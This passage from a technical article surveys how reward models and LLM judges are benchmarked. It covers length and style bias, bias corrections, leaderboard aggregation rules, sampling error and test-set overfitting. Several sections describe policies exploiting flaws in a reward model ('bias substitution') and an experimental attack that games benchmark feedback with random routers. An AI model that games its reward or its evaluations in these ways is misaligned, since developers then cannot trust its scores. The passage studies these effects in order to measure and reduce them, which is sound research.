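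Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in those results, which date from October 2024. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where guessing gets 50%. On hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Of the 20 models with the highest averages, 13 scored below 50% on hard comparisons.

Some more recent results are slightly better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports a hard accuracy of 52.4% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scores near the maximum on RewardBench. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) reports between 44.6% and 60.0% for five smaller reward models. The best was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, which has under 2 billion parameters.

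Hard accuracies from different papers aren't always comparable. RM-Bench's official scoring gives its four domains equal weight, but the BiasReducer averages count every prompt equally, so maths and safety make up 73% of the total. Most reward models do far better on safety than on the other domains, so counting prompts equally raises the average. With equal domain weights, the five models' mean hard accuracy falls from 52.5% to 46.0%, and the best model's falls from 60.0% to 54.9%.

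The length difference between styles also varies by domain. A formatted chat answer is about ten times as long as a concise one, but a formatted code answer is only about a third longer. Even the normal comparisons in chat aren't perfectly matched in length, because the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351.

### A scorer that only measures length

A cheaper check is to see how many real judges beat a scorer that looks only at length. The average of 46% that Frick and colleagues found for their length-only baseline on PPE's correctness pairs hides a large difference between subjects:

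| Subject | Length-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.48 |
| Maths (MATH) | 0.50 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.48 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 0.31 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.52 |
| Mean | 0.46 |

Length barely predicts correctness in four of the five subjects, but in code the shorter program is more often correct. If the longer program is right only 31% of the time, a scorer that always picked the shorter one would be right about 69% of the time, ignoring ties. Among the judges in Frick and colleagues' comparison, only Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B did better than that on code, with 74%. A good code score on this benchmark may therefore partly reflect a preference for short programs.

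On human votes in all languages, the same scorer beat several real reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.8% to 59.3%). This shows how much the vote test rewards length.

### Tests built from rewrites and from votes

JudgeBiasBench, introduced in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), covers more kinds of bias. It adds a chosen bias to answers in a controlled way and measures how this affects a judge's verdicts. It works for both reward models and prompted judges, and the paper found that such biases remain common even in recent large models.

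Liu, Miao and colleagues used the seven parts that deal with superficial quality: length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), emotional tone and concreteness. Their five reward models averaged 67.0%.

They also built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from real votes on unedited answers. They started with 140,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and kept English, single-turn conversations without code where the voter had a clear preference. From these they selected 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown.

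The five reward models agreed with those voters only 32.8% of the time on average. The figure is low partly because the test includes only pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would therefore score 100%. This selection also picks up careless votes, which a good judge should disagree with. A fairer test would add a matching set of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer.

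The two kinds of test can rank judges very differently. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B had the highest hard accuracy of the five on RM-Bench but agreed with only 22.9% of the votes in Arena-StyleConflict. InternLM2-7B-Reward was close behind on RM-Bench and agreed with 50.7%. One possible reason is that RM-Bench pairs contain a definite error, whereas two Arena answers may both be correct, so style can have more influence on the choice.

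### When a preference for length is a bias

People sometimes want long answers. HelpSteer's annotators rated verbosity as a separate attribute, and Arena voters favor it. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative. A reward model trained to predict people's choices should therefore learn some preference for length, and a test should not penalize every such preference.

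But a judge can favor detailed answers without making errors. Suppose a judge adds 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for a detailed one. It prefers the more detailed of two correct answers, which may be what users want, but still scores a short correct answer above a detailed wrong one, by 2 to 1. A judge that added 3 points for detail would prefer the wrong answer, by 3 to 2. RM-Bench's hard comparisons detect the bias in the second judge but not the first, because they test whether style outweighs correctness, not whether it affects the score at all.

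Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) define length bias similarly in *One Bias After Another*. A judge may take length into account, but padding a correct answer shouldn't change whether it beats an incorrect one. They tested five reward models on school maths questions, using correct answers averaging 171 words, incorrect answers averaging 184, and padded versions of the correct answers averaging 477. They measured how often the models preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one, first in its short form and then in its padded form.

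All five models had a length bias, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones did worse in that case, so they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A developer who only checks for a preference for long answers would miss this bias toward short ones.

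The direction of length bias can differ between datasets for the same model. Scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B rose slightly with length on RewardBench 2 (correlation 0.27), although newer models like it tended to penalise padding in the maths test.

When no answer is verifiably correct, a tester can split human votes by whether the longer or the shorter answer won. In Frick and colleagues' data, Starling-RM-34B matched 62.9% of all votes but only 39.2% of those where the shorter answer won. If that subset includes every vote won by the shorter answer, the model matched roughly 79% of the rest. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched fewer votes overall, but it matched 62.7% of the votes where the shorter answer won, the highest share of any judge. The better choice between the two depends on how closely a developer wants to follow voters' preference for longer answers.

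Another approach is to use a judge that scores verbosity separately, so that length is less likely to affect the correctness score. Liu and colleagues tested this with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives both scores. Its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety section. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The team concluded that the model struggles to distinguish correctness from other factors, but the overlap could also mean that it can't tell good maths from bad.

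### What corrections do to easy and hard accuracy

The standard remedy is better training data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team, for example, selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. This takes a lot of resources, and Fein and colleagues' results suggest that it can overcorrect, so several groups have tried methods that need fewer resources.

Shinoda and colleagues compared three bias corrections that need no retraining. The simplest subtracts 0.001 points for every character in an answer. The second uses regression to estimate how reward varies with length across many answers, then subtracts the estimate. For the third, their own method, they found the reward model's neurons whose activity correlates most with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, or words repeated from the prompt, and fixed each at its median value. This affects under 2% of neurons.

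Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted a reward model's training pairs. They estimated how increasing a pair's weight would change the model's losses on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then calculated weights that should make the model better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones, and retrained it with those weights. A second version set separate targets for each subject.

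The table shows RM-Bench accuracy (%) for each method. The last column is easy accuracy minus hard accuracy, which would be near zero for a judge that ignored style.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 32.8 |
| Regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 2.6 |
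| Neurons fixed | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 38.6 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 22.8 |
| Regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 | −20.4 |
| Neurons fixed | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 45.2 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 17.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 29.4 |

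Normal accuracy moves by at most 1.6 points in any row. The corrections change how much style affects the scores, but they don't make the reward models much better at recognising a right answer.

The regression correction removes almost all of GRM's bias but reverses FsfairX's. The corrected FsfairX favours plain answers, scoring 20 points higher when the wrong answer is the elaborate one than when the right answer is. Its average is unchanged, but its hard accuracy rises by 30 points, so reporting hard accuracy alone would make the correction look like a large improvement.

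Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method does not raise hard accuracy by lowering easy accuracy. That is true, but mainly because the method changes so little. The gap between easy and hard accuracy narrows by about 2 points for GRM and widens slightly for FsfairX.

They also used the corrected reward models to label data for DPO training. With FsfairX's labels, a Llama 3 model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval was 49.7% without a correction, 51.2% with the neuron method and 46.9% with the length penalty. Adjusting the win rate for length changed these figures to 37.8%, 39.5% and 44.0%, which moved the length penalty from last to first. So the choice between the two corrections depends on whether users want the extra length.

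Reweighting narrows the gap without reversing it, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet got consistent results over five training runs. But they calculated the weights from RM-Bench losses, so testing on RM-Bench favors the method. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% with three targets and to 73.1% with fifteen, even though the fifteen-target version had the better RM-Bench average.

With three targets, the model got much worse at preferring helpful answers to harmless but alarming prompts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the method to trace most of this damage to a small class of training pairs, and confirmed the cause by removing those pairs. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 2, so the calculation did not have to be repeated for those sizes.

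Fein and colleagues' correction removes one direction from the reward model's internal state. They averaged the states for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1, which gives a direction p for "longer". For an answer with internal state h, the corrected state is:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then computes its score from h′, which has no component along p. This correction shrank the difference between padded and concise answers in the maths test and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa's correlation between score and length on that benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

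The same method reduced the models' dislike of hedging, which had lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average when "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was put before a correct answer. It didn't work for sycophancy. On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, and Fein and colleagues could not reduce this with a single direction without also losing useful agreement or causing other problems.

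BiasReducer edits only the final layer that turns the internal state into a score. Liu, Miao and colleagues first learned directions for seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and a suitable strength for each edit. For a new dataset, the method checks which attributes the scores depend on most and applies the matching edits. It needs answers from that dataset but no labels. These are the accuracies (%) before and after:

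| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 → 66.9 | 22.9 → 39.7 | 73.9 → 75.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 → 54.1 | 36.2 → 43.6 | 70.1 → 78.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 → 55.4 | 20.3 → 56.1 | 63.2 → 76.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3 → 63.9 | 50.7 → 69.6 | 57.8 → 63.7 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 → 63.9 | 34.1 → 45.2 | 70.1 → 74.7 |

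Every score improved, and on average the method beat two baselines that fine-tuned the reward models. However, the main results omit easy accuracy. Any shift towards plainer answers raises both hard accuracy and the Arena-StyleConflict score, so part of the gain could be overcorrection like that caused by regression in FsfairX.

The edits also depend on seeing the test answers in advance, so they suit a developer with a fixed pool of prompts better than one whose policy keeps changing. A small sample is often enough, since 100 unlabelled examples led to the same choice of edits as the full pool in 89% of trials.

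### Bias substitution

A correction can succeed on its target and still make the policy worse in some other way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a length penalty:

reward = score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each. These are the averages without a penalty and with the largest one:

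| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

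Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that the policy stops exploiting one flaw in the reward and exploits a related one instead. Hedging adds words, and reward models already score it lower, so a length penalty gives the policy a second incentive to drop it. That explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. With λ = 8, the penalty subtracts 8 points for every 100 tokens, which may have outweighed the reward model's assessment of quality.

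Length is also correlated with sycophancy. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage agreement, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the regression correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models penalised length after the correction. In three of them, this penalty was stronger than the original length bias, whether that bias had favoured long or short answers. The correction had been fitted to answers from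 many prompts at once. If some questions call for long answers and those answers also score highly, length and score will be correlated overall even when the judge has no length bias within each question, and subtracting that trend creates a bias against long answers.

They then proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can guarantee that a correction worked, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof changes only the policy that training starts from. The test answers, the reward model and the correction stay the same, so every benchmark score does too. With one starting policy the correction succeeds, with another it shifts the bias elsewhere, and with a third it overcorrects. Benchmark scores can still be useful evidence of whether a correction worked, but they can't settle the question alone.

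In their analysis, comparing answers from policies optimised with the original and the corrected reward model settles whether the correction has substituted one bias for another. They recommend doing this with at least two starting policies, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported data to rule out substitution. Twelve had results showing that the policy had improved, but those results didn't track the other biases.

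Liu, Miao and colleagues' later work on BiasReducer partly meets this standard. They trained two policies with GRPO, using RM-Mistral-7B before and after editing as the reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the answers. With the original reward model, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words and their quality rose from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the edited one, the answers grew to only 285 words and quality rose to 4.53. Sycophancy fell with the edited model for both policies. The main training results don't include confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

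## Combining scores into a ranking

A leaderboard has to turn several scores into one order, and the order depends on how it combines them. RewardBench 2 scores each judge on six domains and takes the plain average. The benchmark dates from June 2025, and Malik and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. These are the top seven of the 21 judges in its main table (%):

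| Judge | Average | Instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
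| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 80.9 | 90.9 | 84.1 |

The general models in the table date from 2025, so the table is more useful as an example of how rankings behave than as a guide to the best judge in late 2026.

### Four rules, four orders

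The same domain scores support at least three other reasonable rules. One counts every prompt equally, which gives Focus, with 495 prompts, three times the influence of precise instruction following, with 160. Another ranks each judge by its worst domain. A third also uses the worst domain, but first rescales each domain so that the 21 judges have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here are the resulting ranks out of 21, with scores in brackets:

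| Judge | Average of domains | Average of prompts | Worst domain | Worst domain, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 1 (84.1) | 1 (88.7) | 1 (66.3) | 1= (+0.2) |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 2 (82.1) | 2 (86.7) | 4= (54.4) | 3 (−0.4) |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 3 (80.5) | 3 (85.3) | 8 (48.8) | 5 (−0.7) |
| PGRM | 4 (80.0) | 5 (84.1) | 6 (50.6) | 1= (+0.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 (79.5) | 14 (80.4) | 2 (61.9) | 21 (−2.6) |
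| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 6 (78.4) | 4 (84.4) | 7 (50.0) | 7 (−1.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 (77.7) | 20 (79.1) | 3 (57.5) | 20 (−1.8) |

The Skywork model stays at the top however the scores are combined, but Gemini 2.5 Pro comes fifth, fourteenth, second or last depending on the method. Precise instruction following is the worst domain for all 21 judges, so ranking by worst domain ranks them on those 160 prompts and ignores the other 1,705. Gemini does well on those 160 compared with the other judges. After rescaling, its worst domain is Focus, where it scores 80.5% and the average judge scores 92.7%.

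Rescaling corrects for some domains being harder than others, but it makes each judge's score depend on the other judges in the table. Adding a few weak judges changes the means and standard deviations, which can reorder the rest.

Published averages don't always include the same domains or score them the same way. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain because it doesn't fit the paper's way of testing judges, and reports results on the remaining 1,763 prompts. *VERA* (2026) keeps Ties but has the judge pick an answer, whereas the official score also uses the size of the gaps between scores. The paper warns that its averages are therefore not comparable with published ones. Dropping Ties from the table above would move Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from sixth to third.

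### Sampling error

Some of these differences in rank are too small to mean much. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b scored 54.4% on the 160 instruction-following prompts. The standard error is √(0.544 × 0.456 / 160), or 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.9% is just inside the top of that range.

Gemini judged 12 more prompts correctly than LMUnit. Since both judged the same prompts, the reliability of this gap depends on how many prompts only one of them got right. If there were 30 such prompts, Gemini got 21 right and LMUnit got 9, which would be fairly unusual for two equally good judges. If there were 70, the split was 41 to 29, which could easily be luck. A developer needs the results for individual prompts to find out how many there were.

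Averaging over six domains reduces the error, but the top Skywork model's average still has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the Ties score is treated as an accuracy. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the three small domains (instruction following, maths and Ties), which contain a quarter of the prompts but carry half the weight. Further down the table, eight judges have averages between 75.3 and 76.7, and their order is mostly noise.

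Ranking by worst domain is more vulnerable to noise because the lowest score tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose a judge has a true accuracy of 70% in each of six domains, with 160 prompts each. Its lowest observed score will be about 65% on average. A benchmark with many small domains will therefore make a judge that is equally accurate in all of them appear weak in one.

### Trading one objective for another

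In an average, a judge's gains in some domains can offset a loss in another. *VERA*, for example, adapts prompted judges by training them further on other judges' verdicts and Chatbot Arena votes. Its method beat both comparison methods on all five RewardBench 2 domains other than Safety, but Safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge's 31-point loss lowers a six-domain average by only about 5 points, and a gain of just over 6 points in each of the other domains would offset it.

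Averages can also hide very different strengths. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on different preference data, and the two averaged 63.5% and 66.7%. The lower-ranked model was 11 points better on Factuality but 22 points worse on Focus, so a developer worried mainly about false claims should prefer it.

A weighted average lets developers set their own priorities. Lambert told VentureBeat, in *Your AI models are failing in production*, that benchmarks like RewardBench let users evaluate models on the "dimensions that matter most to them". But a domain's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. Across the 21 judges, instruction-following scores range from 35.0% to 66.3%, while Safety scores range only from 88.1% to 96.9%. With equal weights, instruction following affects the order about three times as much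 as Safety. A developer who wants them to count equally has to rescale the scores or give Safety about three times the weight.

No set of weights is really suitable for an objective that can't be traded off. The worst-domain rule prevents trade-offs, but it treats 66% on a hard test as worse than 67% on an easy one. It usually makes more sense to set a minimum score for each such objective, then average the remaining scores of the judges that pass. A 90% minimum on Safety would exclude four of the 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (88.1%) and Claude Opus 4 (89.5%). All four are within sampling error of 90%, so a developer should test them on more prompts before rejecting them. There should also be a minimum score on harmless prompts, because a judge that always prefers refusals would easily pass RewardBench 2's Safety test.

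A low quantile is a compromise between the average and the minimum. It is the value a fixed fraction of the way up the sorted domain scores, with 0 giving the minimum and 0.5 the median. With six domains, the 0.2 quantile is the second-lowest score. On the unscaled scores in Malik and colleagues' table, this rule ranks the top Skywork model first with 77.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 75.5% and Claude Opus 4 third with 74.9%. Claude Opus 4 ranks tenth by the plain average, mainly because of its 41.9% on instruction following, which does not affect the quantile.

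PPE provides some evidence for using low quantiles. Frick and colleagues trained one chat model with each of nine reward models and had people vote on the results. They rescaled the reward models' benchmark scores on six categories of prompt, such as maths, coding and easy questions, and tried combining them using different quantiles. For nearly every measure, lower quantiles correlated better with the votes for the trained models. The highest correlation for accuracy was 0.80.

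Frick and colleagues suggest that the weakest domains matter most because a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but their experiment used DPO, which gives the policy less chance than PPO to find and exploit a weakness. With nine models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 is about 0.3 to 0.96, and the paper's headline correlation was already 0.77 without this method. The result is a reason to look at a judge's weak domains, but it is too uncertain to justify a particular quantile. It also may not apply to conflicts between objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, because the categories were kinds of prompt rather than objectives.

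### Biases that cancel out

Combining scores causes a different problem when the scores measure a bias that can go in either direction. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether judges that do well on RewardBench also have socially desirable preferences. Some of their tests have a right answer, such as preferring a safe response to an unsafe one. Others use StereoSet, a dataset in which a sentence about a person has one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

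Published RewardBench scores were available for 24 of their judges. Eleven are chat models trained with DPO, and 13 are dedicated reward models. The table gives rank correlations with the benchmark score.

| Social measure | All 24 judges | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
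| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Avoiding stereotypes, all types combined | 0.14 | 0.74 |

The −0.37 correlation mostly reflects the mix of models, rather than a tendency for better reward models to be more sexist. The DPO-trained chat models show little gender preference on average and tend to have lower benchmark scores, while dedicated reward models favour gender stereotypes whether they rank high or low. The correlation could also be due to chance (p = 0.07). The positive results for race and religion also come from differences between model families, and they disappear when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compare models within the same family.

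Biases in opposite directions can cancel in an overall score. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 preferred the continuation that contradicts the stereotype in 49% of all pairs, close to the neutral 50%, but the rate was 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion. A policy trained with this judge could pick up the gender bias even though the overall score looks neutral. Averaging each category's distance from 50%, regardless of direction, would have revealed the problem.

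A second test of the same bias can give a different result. ArmoRM had almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about people at work, the best result among the five judges that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. On StereoSet, it had the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes.

The results also depended on how the researchers worded the prompts. With the original prompts, the judge InternLM2-7B-Reward stood out for avoiding stereotypes, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, that figure fell to 13% and the model slightly favoured stereotypes, as most of the others did.

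The change was even larger on a test of everyday moral judgment. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 39% when the prompt asked whether an action was acceptable and the response being scored was a description of the action. When the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable action, the model scored 99.6% and moved from last of the five judges to first. These figures come from corrected pairs, because Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that about half of their original pairs for this test had joined unrelated texts.

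Changing only the batch size altered between 2% and 20% of the decisions on the "he" and "she" sentences, so a small lead on such a test is not evidence that one judge is better than another.

### Choosing tests where judges disagree

Rankings from different benchmarks can look more consistent than they are when the comparison includes very bad models. Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own reward models across several benchmarks and found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and at 0.89 with PPE's human votes. But they had deliberately made three of the 17 bad by training them on reversed labels. These three ranked at the bottom on four of the five tests compared. On the fifth, PPE's human votes, two ranked at the bottom and the third in the middle. Without the three, the correlations fall to about 0.78 and 0.48, so the benchmarks agree much less about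 which of the working models is best.

One way to separate good judges is to test them only where they disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a version of this called PMDC in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They took 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, rewrote them to reduce overlap with training data, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. They then scored all the answers with ten reward models and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.

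For every two reward models, PMDC then finds the pairs of answers on which their preferences differ most. Suppose model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3, while model B scores them 0.4 and 0.8. A scores the first answer 0.6 higher and B scores the second 0.4 higher, so the discrepancy is 1.0. PMDC keeps the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairings, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 picks the better answer, and a reward model wins a point if it agrees with Claude and its opponent doesn't. A Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

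The order was very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its test pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first in Malik and colleagues' table, came last with 24.9%, two places below an old and much smaller model based on DeBERTa.

PMDC picks pairs on which two judges mostly disagree, so when one is right the other is usually wrong, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. The 24.9% therefore doesn't mean the model is wrong about three-quarters of ordinary answers. The method can show which judge is better where they differ most, but not how often they differ.

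Luo and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks may overestimate how robust the Skywork model is. The two tests may also measure different things. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether an answer is correct, while Claude's instructions list seven qualities, including depth, clarity and conciseness. In one of the paper's examples, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't jump off cliffs en masse. Claude preferred the more comprehensive answer, and the Skywork model preferred the shorter one. Luo and colleagues count this as a length bias, but a user who wanted a quick answer might also prefer the shorter one.

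The preference isn't unique to Claude, though. On 200 of the pairs, the majority vote of three researchers matched Claude's choice 94.5% of the time, and two other language models agreed with Claude about as often. The ranking was also stable over five runs with different prompts and answers, while results varied much more when the same number of test pairs was chosen at random. The rescaling is a greater concern because a single extreme score squeezes the rest of a reward model's scores together, which could affect which disagreements PMDC selects.

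Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 PMDC pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2. They report that its overall score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. However, the six domain scores they give after fine-tuning average 58.0%, so the gain appears to be 1.2 points rather than 3.1. If every prompt counts equally, the score falls from 60.8% to 60.2%, because the model got worse on two of the largest domains, Focus and Safety.

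### Leaked and reused test sets

A reward model can also rank highly because its training data overlaps with the benchmark. It can learn the preferred answers to the overlapping prompts without getting any better at judging new ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that Skywork's developers removed 4,957 of roughly 80,000 preference pairs (about 6%) from their training data because these pairs overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

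RewardBench 2 allows a fairer comparison because most of its prompts were unreleased. On this benchmark, the score of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model fell only from 75.8% to 75.3% in the later release, for which the developers had removed the overlap. However, Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own. They suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

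Developers can overfit to a test set without seeing its contents. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a judge, all with a true accuracy of 50% on instruction following, and scores each on the same 160 prompts. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 60% by luck. A developer who repeatedly adjusts the best version and retests it will select for luck each time.

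Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, analyse how overfitting grows when a benchmark has many criteria. With a single score, leaderboard organisers can limit overfitting by announcing only clear new records. If scores run from 0 to 100 and a record must beat the last by at least 1 point, they can announce at most about 100 records, however many versions developers submit. Each announcement reveals something about the hidden test items, so keeping the number of announcements small also keeps overfitting low.

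With several criteria, many more models can be the best at something. In one of Allouah and Duchi's examples, three successive models have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. If both criteria count equally, their average error rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and only the second model improves on what came before. But the third sets a record for users who care only about the second criterion. If users can choose any weights, the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

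Allouah and Duchi prove how the number of test items needed to keep the best scores accurate grows with k, the number of submissions, each of which may depend on earlier results. For a fixed number of criteria, it grows in proportion to log k. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. These are worst-case results, for developers who exploit the feedback as effectively as possible.

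Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They submitted thousands of random routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of two existing models. They kept the routers that looked promising from the feedback and combined them by majority vote. They counted a false winner whenever the combined router ranked first on the reused test items but not on a held-out set.

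A false winner emerged in 95.2% of trials when the feedback gave results on each criterion for any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every criterion. The figure was 48.5% when the feedback included only new records on the overall score. On one benchmark, HELM Capabilities, announcing only improvements of more than half a percentage point cut the rate from 93% to 67% with separate criteria, and from 56% to 8% with a single score.

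Three of the four attacks submitted 32,768 random routers, which ordinary developers don't do, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work runs into this problem. They cite earlier studies of image recognition benchmarks and of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little serious overfitting. Those studies mostly concerned single scores, whereas judge benchmarks usually publish one for each domain. A developer needs those separate scores to see a judge's weaknesses, but tuning against them leads to overfitting sooner. The safest course is to set some test items aside and use them only for the final comparison. In Allouah and Duchi's experiments, the attack never ranked first on the held-out items.

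## Checking whether the ranking predicts the trained model

A ranking only measures agreement with labels, so it may not help anyone choose a judge even if it is free of leaks and sampling error. To check, researchers use each of several judges to train a policy or to choose among a policy's answers. They then compare the results with the judges' benchmark scores, usually by correlation.

Four of the benchmarks described earlier come with an experiment of this kind:

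| Study | Judges | Method | Policy | Who graded the result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chatbot Arena visitors | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Mostly automatic checks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Mostly automatic checks | 0.72 |
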